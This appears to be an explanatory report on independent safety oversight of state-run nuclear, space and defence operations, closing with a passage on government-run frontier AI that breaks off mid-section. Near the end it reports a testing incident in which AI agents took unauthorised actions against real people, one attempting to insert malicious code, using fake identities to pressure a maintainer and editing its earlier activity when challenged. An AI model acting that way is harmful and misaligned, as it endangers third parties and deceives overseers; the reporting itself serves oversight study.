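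The last annual report in the series warned that a lack of skilled staff was "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety", according to The Ferret's *'Devastating' nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*. In 2017 the MoD stopped publishing the reports, citing national security. A minister told Parliament that adversaries could exploit the information, that ministers still received independent assessments, and that duty holders still had to answer for safety (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*).

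The researcher Peter Burt asked for the 2015–16 report. In December 2018, the ICO's *Decision notice* (2018) accepted the MoD's national security argument but rejected its claim that publication would harm the effective conduct of public affairs. The regulator was willing to release part of the report, according to Peace News. Burt wanted all of it, the MoD wanted to release less, and the dispute went to a tribunal.

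Shortly before the hearing in December 2019, the MoD released four pages. According to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*, they showed that DNSR had too few staff to complete all its "essential tasks". In September 2020 the tribunal ruled for the MoD on grounds of national security, defence and international relations, according to the barristers' chambers 5 Essex. The ruling did not become public until the following July.

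The tribunal was independent of the ministry, so its decision deserves some weight. A detailed account of faults and staff shortages might help an enemy estimate how many submarines could go to sea. But it is hard to see how the four pages could have endangered anyone, and they showed that the safety regulator could not do its whole job, which the public had good reason to know. Burt also pointed out in *Peter Burt Skeleton Argument* that the MoD itself had said some of the withheld information was already in the previous year's published report. The Ferret reported that the MoD later refused to release its reasons for withholding the reports, partly because this might "prejudice relations between the UK and Scottish governments". The Scottish government opposes nuclear weapons, so this concern was at least partly political.

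The Defence Safety Authority still publishes an annual report with some findings on submarines, but it does not replace a detailed report on nuclear safety. Even a regulator outside the ministry can lose control over what it publishes. In July 2026 the US Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE on how to review documents for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

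### Access terms to settle before work starts

An operator has more reason to agree to generous terms while it still needs permission to begin. The terms should be in a statute or, if that is impossible, in a published agreement, and should cover at least the following points:

1. **Who decides what inspectors need.** The regulator should decide. An operator that disagrees can appeal, but it should hand over the document first unless the inspector lacks clearance.
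2. **Clearance.** An agency other than the operator should vet inspectors by a fixed deadline. Enough of them need clearance before the work starts to cover illness and resignations.
3. **Deadlines.** A request that the operator has not answered within, say, 30 days should count as a refusal. The regulator should then report it to the minister and to a legislative committee with clearance, and the operator should not approve or start any work that the request concerns.
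4. **Drafts, meetings and databases.** Inspectors need to see proposed changes to safety rules and reports of minor incidents while they can still influence the outcome.
5. **Mixed sites.** Access should cover the whole site, because a fire in an ordinary building can spread to a dangerous one.
6. **Information from allies.** The government should get its allies' consent for inspectors to see shared designs before it signs the contract for the equipment.
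7. **Workers.** Staff should be able to take a secret safety concern to a cleared inspector without breaking secrecy law or asking their manager.
8. **Exemptions.** Each one should name the rule it lifts, the reason and the senior official responsible, and should expire within a year. Inspections should continue in the meantime.
9. **Publication.** The regulator should write both the secret and the public version of each report. The operator can ask for cuts, but a cleared person who works for neither side should settle disputes by a fixed date and confirm that the public version is fair. If almost everything has to stay secret, the regulator should still publish the number of serious findings and how many of them are overdue for repair.

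## Protecting the regulator from its own government

Good access terms are little help if a government can leave inspectors' posts empty, dismiss their leaders or cut their budget. Moving a regulator out of the ministry that operates the hazard doesn't remove this risk, because the same government usually still appoints and funds it. A statute can give the regulator's leaders fixed terms and limit the grounds for removing them. It can also give the operator no say over the regulator's budget and staff, guarantee a right to publish, and restrict the orders that ministers can give. Several of these safeguards have failed recently.

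### A five-member board with one member

The law gives the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the US Department of Energy on its weapons plants, some protection from party politics. The president nominates five nuclear safety experts for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. But nothing forces a president to nominate anyone. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that the Board had not had five members since 2017.

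The Board needs three members for a quorum. It first went without one from October 2023 to July 2024, under President Biden, and lost its quorum again when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. Thomas Summers left that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Lee's term ends in October 2027. The White House said in October 2025 that it was interviewing candidates, The Spokesman-Review reported. More than a year later, it still had not nominated enough candidates, according to the Arms Control Association's notice for a November briefing, *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

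The rules on terms make the shortage worse. A term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so Lee joined nearly two years into her term and cannot serve another. Congress also wanted more turnover, because a 2018 assessment had found the members divided and dysfunctional, so it stopped them from staying past their terms except to preserve a quorum. The Board had no quorum when Summers's term ended, so he had to leave.

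By January 2026 the Board had gone a year without a quorum, so it can no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, and can give DOE only non-binding advice. Its staff of about 120 still inspect sites, and Summers had let senior Board officials demand reports from DOE. In 2025, DOE told GAO that the vacancies did not affect its daily dealings with the Board, while Board officials feared that DOE would take them less seriously. DOE refused the Board information eight times in the first half of 2026, which fits this fear, although DOE might have refused a full Board as well.

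It is not clear that anyone set out to weaken the Board. Biden's nominee, Ike White, won unanimous support from a Senate committee in September 2024 but was still waiting for a full Senate vote late that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 35 No. 48*. He never joined the Board. Summers said he saw signs that the Trump administration supported the Board, and both the White House and the House wanted to increase its 2026 budget, according to The Colorado Coalition. A regulator can therefore have money, staff and expressions of support and still lose its main power through neglect.

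The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, had all five of its members by December 2025. The administration wanted the NRC to license reactors quickly, and vacancies could have slowed that down. Vacancies at an advisory board mostly mean less criticism. A quorum rule can even protect members of a body the government needs. The White House apparently postponed firing a member of the National Transportation Safety Board until the Senate had confirmed someone else, because the firing would have left the agency unable to function, according to Eno Transportation Weekly's *NTSB’s Graham Resigning from Board* (2026).

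A legislature could give the government a similar reason to fill an advisory board's seats, for example by forbidding the operator to start new hazardous operations while the board lacks a quorum. A simpler rule would let members serve until their successors take office.

### Removal before and after Trump v. Slaughter

A fixed term protects a regulator only if the government can't end it early. For 90 years, the main US precedent on this was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and Humphrey's executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court held that Congress could bar presidents from removing such commissioners except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly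 judicial, and so did not belong to the president alone. Congress relied on this ruling when it created the NRC in 1974.

In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first NRC commissioner ever fired by a president, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Hanson said he was fired without cause. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Ho Nieh took over Hanson's term, which runs to June 2029, and later became chairman. NRC terms are staggered so that one ends each year, but this does little to slow a president who can also dismiss members.

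Trump had also dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and her case reached the Supreme Court. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to the president.
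2. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them.
3. An agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues in the government's name.
4. The FTC does all of these things, so Congress cannot protect its members from dismissal.

This is close to the unitary executive theory that the Justice Department has long used to oppose lawsuits between agencies. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the central bank's distinct history.

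### What the ruling means for the NRC

The Court decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service says similar protections at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing". The NRC's members are unlikely to keep theirs, because the NRC writes binding rules, grants licences and fines companies. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Jud Mathews has no doubt that they have lost their protection. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) reported in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that the dissenting justices also expected the NRC to lose its independence.

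Chief Justice Roberts defended the result as more democratic, because officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters. This is a serious argument, since an independent regulator can repeat a mistake for years while voters can do nothing about it. It is much less convincing when the government also runs or promotes the hazard, because the president is then responsible for the project and can dismiss anyone who refuses to approve it.

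Mathews predicts that nuclear accidents will be more likely after the ruling unless other safeguards improve. The ruling's effect would be hard to isolate because the NRC had already lost much of its independence. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the White House was reviewing all of the NRC's draft rules and had moved some of the NRC's authority to DOE.

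Some protection remains, because the NRC must still find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" before it licenses a reactor, and a court can overturn a licence that doesn't meet this test. But judges are not reactor experts and usually become involved after the decision. Mathews also hopes that insurers will charge careless companies more, but this would do little at a weapons plant, where the government covers most of the contractor's nuclear liability.

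Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote, and the Senate can reject nominees. The Court also did not rule out removal protections for members of a body that uses no executive power, which might include a purely advisory one. The United States may therefore have to choose between a regulator that can stop dangerous work and one whose members the president cannot fire. Britain does not face this choice, because Parliament can write grounds for removal into any regulator's statute.

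### Who paid NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and engineers had asked in vain for images of the damage while the crew was still in orbit. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's safety staff depended for funding on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check, and lacked the means to do detailed analysis of their own. In meetings they could either approve the programme's conclusions or argue against people who had more information.

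The investigators recommended an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to depart from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006 it moved much of the work to the engineering departments of its field centres. This arrangement was less separate than the investigators had proposed, but NASA's rules still barred projects from controlling these engineers' funding.

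The new arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since most risky flights also end safely. The two officials could object openly, which the safety staff had failed to do in 2003, but Griffin was also responsible for completing the space station when he overruled them.

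An agency with its own budget can still lose control over its staff. GAO reported that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board spent 18 months preparing a plan to recruit and develop staff, then withdrew it in February 2025 to comply with a presidential order. To be more secure, a regulator needs legal authority over its own hiring and a budget that the legislature approves directly, preferably for several years at a time.

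### Publishing without permission

The Board has kept its right to publish better than it has kept its members. It must release its formal recommendations for public comment, but it can no longer issue any. It has also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports. But in July 2026 it still sent Congress the list of refused requests it must submit every six months, signed only by Lee.

The list included DOE's technical reviews of two projects at the Pantex weapons plant. DOE had permanently exempted both projects from basic nuclear safety rules, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board wanted to check the reasons. Publishing the list did not get the documents released, but Congress learned which decisions nobody outside DOE could check. A duty to report by a fixed date especially helps a weakened regulator, because its leaders do not have to decide whether to provoke the government.

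### Britain's steer to its nuclear regulators

Governments can also influence a regulator by telling it what to value. On 26 November 2025, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, issued a "strategic steer" asking the nuclear sector to modernise and expand its civil and defence work. He later wrote that he expected regulators as well as industry to take these priorities into account. The steer does not change the law, so the Office for Nuclear Regulation can still refuse permission for an unsafe plant.

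The UK government also plans to change the law, which limits ONR to safety, security and related purposes and does not let it consider the wider benefits of nuclear power. In its March 2026 policy paper, the government promised ONR an objective to "further the delivery" of its growth, climate and national security goals, but elsewhere in the paper called this the "ability to consider" them. If ONR were only able to consider growth, it could still decide that safety matters more in a particular case, but a duty to further growth would require it to justify decisions that hold growth back.

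The government argues that "delay has a cost". A late power station leaves Britain more dependent on imported gas and slows its response to climate change. If fossil fuels replace the station's output, the air pollution can also kill people. A late submarine could weaken the nuclear deterrent. The government also thinks that some safety work achieves nothing. It points out that regulators' guidance sets a target of limiting the public's yearly radiation dose from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. The comparison suggests that the target is strict, but it doesn't show how much an operator should spend to prevent a rare accident.

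Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science policy at the University of Sussex, argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (nuclear-news, 2026) that the government has assumed most of its case. The review behind the reforms took the commitment to nuclear power as given, without comparing it with alternatives, which they consider cheaper and faster. They also say the review called regulators too cautious without making its evidence easy to check. They think part of the pressure comes from the military, because civil nuclear spending provides the submarine industry with more than £5 billion a year in support.

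If wind farms and storage could replace a late reactor, delaying it for a careful safety review would cost the country much less than the government suggests. That argument doesn't apply to submarines, which have no comparable substitute. Stirling and Johnstone's military figure is an estimate of a subsidy, and does not show that ONR has approved anything unsafe. But they are right that the government has an interest of its own, since it buys and operates the submarines and also wrote the steer.

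Ministers can reasonably decide how much risk the country should accept and how much to spend on reducing it. They should do this before a particular case arises, through published rules that apply to every operator. The government has convened an expert panel on acceptable nuclear risk, but said it would take "additional action" if the result did not achieve what the government intended. That statement makes the panel's advice look less independent than it may be.

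The statute should forbid ministers to tell the regulator what to conclude about a particular plant or vessel that the state runs. If ministers believe that national security justifies the risk, they could overrule the regulator in writing and inform Parliament, in secret if necessary. The regulator would not have to call a submarine safe just because the country needs it at sea.

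## Measuring whether independent oversight makes state operators safer

Independent oversight costs money and can delay important work, so a government has good reason to ask whether it makes state operators safer. The ideal study would put some state-run sites under an external regulator, leave similar sites to regulate themselves, and count the harm at both. The main studies instead compare public plants with private ones, or the same plants before and after a change in ownership or enforcement, so each answers only part of the question.

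### Public and private plants under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on power plants, hospitals and water utilities, because public bodies and private firms run all three in much the same way. Their air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. Their drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, most of them public. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

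| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private firms | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water monitoring and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
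| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and public ownership added about one percentage point. The largest gap was in monitoring violations, such as failing to test water often enough. Konisky and Teodoro consider these a better test of management than health violations, which may result from a polluted water source.

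The evidence on punishment is weaker because only the gap in fines was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro give the other two gaps some weight because their data include almost every regulated plant. But even data on every plant would cover only a few years, so chance could still explain a small difference.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that a regulator punishes a violation when tolerating it would be worse for the regulator than punishing it. A regulator that punishes a public body is more likely to lose on appeal, and it may depend on that body's services or see its managers as fellow public servants. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not measure any of these factors directly. Public plants may also break the rules because they are short of money, in which case bigger fines could make matters worse. Konisky and Teodoro suggest reforms ranging from subsidies to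 tougher enforcement and privatisation.

Only 15 of the power plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the water utilities were federal, so the results mostly describe state and local government, not defence ministries. When Konisky and Teodoro included other types of plant, the gap between public and private compliance with air rules was no longer significant. The same regulators covered public bodies and firms, so the study shows that external regulation works less well on public bodies, but it can't show how public bodies would behave without it.

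### Nuclear plants before and after a sale

The profit motive might threaten safety as much as public ownership does. In the years around 2001, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the ones that utilities kept. The sellers are often called "public utilities" because they served the public at regulated prices, but most were private companies. The study is therefore more about competition and profit than state ownership.

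After they were sold, the reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes, which usually indicate a malfunction. Workers also received less radiation. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare. Hausman suggests that competition made owners more careful because a plant that shuts down loses profitable electricity sales. This incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation.

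Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. At most, there is good evidence that profit did not make these plants clearly more dangerous under a strong regulator.

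Some evidence suggests that a state operator can improve without being sold. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate companies but kept ownership. Forced outages fell by 25%. However, outages measure reliability, and a plant can run reliably while its managers ignore a rare but serious hazard.

### What outside monitors changed in France

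A French study addresses oversight more directly. Pascariello's *Inspections highlight worrying safety lapses at French nuclear power plants* describes the utility EDF as state-backed. EDF ran 58 reactors at 19 sites. Since 2006, French law has required a local commission to monitor each site. Its members include elected officials, environmental groups and plant workers' unions. The commission questions the managers and informs the public, but it cannot order the plant to do anything.

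The commissions' budgets ranged from €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, used these differences to estimate the effect of more monitoring. A plant that looks dangerous may attract more monitoring, so a direct comparison of rich and poor commissions could mislead. They therefore used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts, which changed the commissions' budgets but were unrelated to the plants.

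An extra €2,000 a year for monitoring made managers about 1% more likely to follow the rules on reporting incidents, but it did not significantly increase the care they took over safety. Bizet and colleagues separated honesty from safety by looking at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot hide because the electricity supply changes. In a later version with data going back to 1978, they again found that monitoring improved reporting but had little or no direct effect on safety.

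This suggests that a body without legal powers may make an operator more open without making it much safer. A rise in reported incidents can therefore be a sign of better oversight. The commissions worked alongside a national regulator with its own inspectors, so the study measures what they added to existing regulation.

Inspectors with legal powers may have a larger effect. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen) found that US nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents, and their staff had less emergency training. Distance makes inspection harder, but remote plants may also differ in other ways, such as how easily they recruit experienced staff.

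### Fining the US Postal Service

The US Postal Service offers the most direct test of fines, because Congress removed its immunity from them while its work stayed the same. Until September 1998, the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, could only send it notices. After that, OSHA could fine it like a private employer. Senator Mike Enzi promised that the change would "dramatically improve" safety, according to the Congressional Record (1998).

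The Postal Service certainly had room to improve. In 1996 it had more than nine injuries and illnesses for every hundred workers, according to OSHA's *Enforcement Guidance for the U.S. Postal Service* (1999). Four years after the new law took effect, the rate was still above nine. It then fell substantially, as a comparison of OSHA's *Federal Injury and Illness Statistics for Fiscal Year 2002* with OSHA's *Federal Injury and Illness Statistics for Fiscal Year 2008 (Final)* shows:

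| Cases per 100 employees | 2002 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal Service, all cases | 9.39 | 6.53 | −30% |
| Rest of federal government, all cases | 3.85 | 3.37 | −12% |
| Postal Service, cases with lost work time | 2.50 | 2.20 | −12% |
| Rest of federal government, cases with lost work time | 1.73 | 1.57 | −9% |

The Postal Service's total injury rate fell much faster than the rest of the government's, but its rate of injuries serious enough to keep people off work fell only slightly faster. The Postal Service may have prevented mainly minor injuries, or recorded fewer of them. There is some reason to suspect the records, since OSHA (2011) cited eight of the ten postal facilities it inspected for breaking the rules on recording injuries. But OSHA had chosen those facilities because of workers' complaints, so they may not be typical.

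The improvement may also have had causes other than fines. Occupational Health & Safety's *King-Sized Effort* (2005) credited a partnership between managers and unions with a 36% fall in reported injuries since 2001. The threat of fines may have encouraged the partnership, but the injury rates can't show whether it did. In January 1999, the Postal Service also changed how it recorded injuries, which makes earlier figures hard to compare with later ones. OSHA at first suspended its planned inspections of postal sites, so the new enforcement started slowly.

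No sound study seems to separate the effect of the fines from these other changes. A useful one would compare injuries at postal sorting centres with those at private parcel companies before and after 1998, using the same definition of injury throughout.

### Aircraft losses before and after 2010

Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, but they are rarer and vary more by chance. OSHA's tables, including those in *Federal Injury and Illness Statistics for Fiscal Year 2003* and *Federal Injury and Illness Statistics for Fiscal Year 2004 (Final)*, list 10 Postal Service deaths in 2002, 20 in 2003 and 10 in 2004. These counts are too small to show that its workplaces became twice as dangerous for one year and then recovered.

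Military aircraft losses are rarer still. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, so it is tempting to compare losses in the decades before and after. Suppose an air force would expect four losses in ten years if nothing changed, and then has only two under its new regulator. If accidents happen independently, the chance of exactly *k* losses is e^(−4) × 4^k / k!. The table compares this with the chances if the regulator had really halved the risk:

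| Losses in ten years | If the risk is unchanged (four expected) | If the risk has halved (two expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 14% |
| 1 | 7% | 27% |
| 2 | 15% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 57% | 14% |

If the risk had not changed, the air force would still have a 24% chance of two losses or fewer, so a halving of the losses does not prove that the risk fell. Even if the regulator had halved the risk, there would also be a 14% chance of four or more losses, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the regulator had no effect.

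If we require a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, a single decade would have to pass without any losses to show that the risk had fallen. A regulator that had halved the risk would need about 50 years to have a four-in-five chance of meeting that standard. Even this assumes that we know the old risk exactly. If we know only that there were four losses in one decade and two in the next, chance would produce a fall at least that large about 34% of the time.

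British military aviation also changed in other ways. The Royal Air Force retired its Nimrod patrol aircraft and its Harriers around 2010 and 2011, and British combat operations in Afghanistan ended in 2014. A fair comparison would measure accidental losses per flying hour against those of similar aircraft in an allied air force that did not change its regulator. Near misses are more common than accidents and could give an earlier answer, but a new regulator may persuade crews to report more of them.

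The same caution applies to defence as a whole. The Defence Safety Authority counted two confirmed safety-related deaths of service personnel in the year to March 2026, slightly fewer than in each of the previous two years, and rightly warned against complacency. The much longer accident-free record of US naval reactors is stronger evidence, but it can't show whether self-regulation was the reason.

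### Better measures and how people can game them

A good measure changes often enough to be useful each year and is hard for an operator to improve without reducing the risk. Counts of audits or committee meetings fail the second test. The Defence Safety Authority found that governance activity, internal assurance and expressions of confidence did not reliably predict safe outcomes.

Injury rates are a better measure, but the first figures can be too low. The Postal Service first reported 6.55 injuries and illnesses per hundred employees for 2015, then raised the figure to 6.85 after employees filed late claims, according to USPS's *OSHA Illness and Injury Rate*. Weather can also affect the rate. USPS's *Ensure a Safe Workplace and Engaged Workforce* attributes most of a 12% rise in 2014 to a severe winter.

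Four other measures are often more informative for a state operator:

| Measure | Worrying sign | How someone could game it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue actions | Serious hazards remain after the deadline | Extend the deadline, or close an action once a plan exists | Keep the original date and inspect a sample of closed actions |
| Repeat findings | The same fault returns, or appears at another site | Give the fault a new name | Let the regulator classify faults across all sites |
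| Work stopped | Nobody stops work despite known hazards | Stop only unimportant jobs, or call a safety stop "maintenance" | Ask who wanted to continue and what changed before the restart |
| Time to disclosure | Months pass before outsiders learn of a fault | Start the clock when the internal investigation ends | Start it at the first record of the fault |

The Defence Safety Authority's backlog of enforcement actions grew in 2025/26, which could mean that units were slow to fix problems or that inspectors found more of them. Overdue actions are better evidence when the regulator lists their age and severity, because a single dangerous fault left open for five years is much harder to excuse than a growing backlog.

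Repeat findings help show whether an operator applies what it learns at one site to its others. In 2009 and 2010, OSHA inspections found breaches of electrical safety standards at 42 postal sites, according to the US Department of Labor. ISHN's *U.S. Postal Service gets whacked broadside* reported that OSHA then asked for an order covering every postal facility in the country, the first time it had sought such a remedy against any employer. Site-by-site fines had apparently not been enough to fix a national problem. The Postal Service contested the citations but later agreed to a settlement.

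A new regime can also make repeat findings look rarer than they are. OSHA did not let inspectors count notices from before September 1998 as previous offences, so the Postal Service started with none on record. This was fair because the notices had never been legally binding, but anyone measuring repeat faults should still include them.

Stopped work is the hardest of these measures to interpret. A rise may mean that conditions are getting worse, or that staff feel more able to object. The Defence Safety Authority reported that the ministry's equipment organisation had stopped some activity to preserve safety, even though this reduced military capability. This is an encouraging sign that the organisation prioritised safety, but also a sign that it was short of skilled staff. A target for the number of stoppages would be a mistake, because people could meet it by interrupting harmless work.

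Evaluators should measure time to disclosure separately for the regulator, other affected governments and the public. After the fuel fault at the Vulcan test reactor, for example, Scotland's environmental regulator found out long before the public. An operator might also meet a deadline by publishing a notice too vague to be useful, so someone with clearance should compare the notice with the original record.

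A government that plans to change its regulator should record these measures for several years beforehand and keep the definitions the same afterwards, which would make the results much easier to judge. If it cannot move every site to the new regulator at once, it could choose the order by lottery among sites with similar hazards, then compare those that have moved with those still waiting. Sites with an urgent danger should move first and be excluded from the comparison.

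## Designing oversight for AI that a government builds or runs

Private companies train almost all *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. But governments already test these models, use them in secret work and influence when companies release them. Some people also want governments to own the companies. A ministry that runs a frontier model is a state operator and raises the same questions about law, independence and secrecy as a ministry that runs a reactor.

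### How far governments already run frontier AI

Switzerland, Spain and Singapore have public laboratories that build AI, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). The leading models still come from companies.

Britain concentrates on testing. Its AI Security Institute examines models before companies release them and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective but point out that it cannot legally compel companies to share models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have given it early access to recent models. In July 2026 Parliament heard that legislation might eventually follow, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

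The United States also relies on voluntary access. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 executive order rejected licensing but created a 30-day process through which companies can show the government new models before release. In August the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

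The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency has used Mythos, a frontier model from Anthropic, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic built the model, but the agency decides what to connect it to and what to use it for, so the agency controls much of the risk.

### Would public ownership make AI safer?

Schneier and Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into US government agencies if investors abandon them. Their reasons are mostly economic, but they also make a safety argument. Both companies' founders promised to develop AI more responsibly than their competitors, but market incentives then pushed the companies to protect their investors. A public laboratory would have no investors, and Congress could supervise it more rigorously than venture capitalists do. The laboratory could also limit training according to how it would help or harm the public.

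But a state laboratory would have its own pressures. At Windscale, the demand for plutonium took the place of the profit motive. Public ownership would also remove a private supplier's ability to refuse a customer, which is an existing safeguard, because a government agency could not easily refuse its own government. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

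The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett think advanced AI may deserve the kind of state control that applies to nuclear technology, because it could help someone disrupt a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replies that a government can fence off a reactor but not code that has already spread to millions of laptops. He accepts that the argument for state control is strongest for the few most capable models, but expects nationalised laboratories to produce slower and less capable AI, even if it is safer.

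In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes any form of government ownership of AI. He thinks generally applicable regulation can deal with the risks, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. Government ownership also creates a safety problem, because a government that owned one laboratory would have a reason to write safety rules that suited that laboratory.

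A government's financial stake in an AI company does not provide oversight by itself. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the public half of every "systemically important" AI company and pay Americans a yearly dividend. A government that shares in the profits might become less willing to delay a profitable release.

The Cairo Review expects government control of AI to grow in stages without a takeover. The government would first obtain reports and test results, then require permission for some training runs or releases, and later direct computing capacity and secret development. The government would consider seizing a company only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. A dangerous new capability, a major training run that officials discovered too late, military dependence on AI or a Chinese breakthrough could all speed this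 up.

Gradual government control seems the most likely path, since much of the first stage is already in place. In 2026 the US government also temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, over a suspected way around its safeguards, although nobody had settled who had the authority to decide. Gradual control makes oversight harder to plan because no sale or takeover marks when the government becomes an operator. A safety law should therefore apply whenever a public body trains a frontier model, holds a copy or directs its use, whoever owns the company.

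### Which AI rules bind the state?

Most AI rules cover at least some civilian work by governments, but they largely exclude defence.

| Rules | Civilian AI run by the state | Defence and national security AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Apply to public authorities | Exclude systems used only for these purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Apply to public authorities | Exclude defence, and let states leave out national security |
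| White House rules for US agencies (2025) | Require safeguards for "high-impact" uses | Exclude national security systems |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | Main duties fall on large companies | Main duties fall on large companies |

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, if a defence ministry lends its model to a hospital, the Act can apply to that use. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, so it might not cover a laboratory accident, even at a civilian agency. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own public bodies.

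The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to national security work, but that work must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The rules do not cover national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. President Biden issued a separate framework for these systems in 2024. Both are executive policies, so a president can replace them without Congress.

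The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a test written for companies. Even if a state rewrote its law to include federal agencies, it could not enforce the law against them without Congress's clear consent, as Kentucky learned when it tried to make them get air pollution permits. A large contractor could be covered, but California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal agency could weaken the law through the terms it negotiates.

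### When government testers caused the incident

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute had a safety incident while testing how well *AI agents*, models that use software tools and carry out many steps on their own, could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

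In 10 of the 122 test runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

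The institute's figures make it possible to compare the models:

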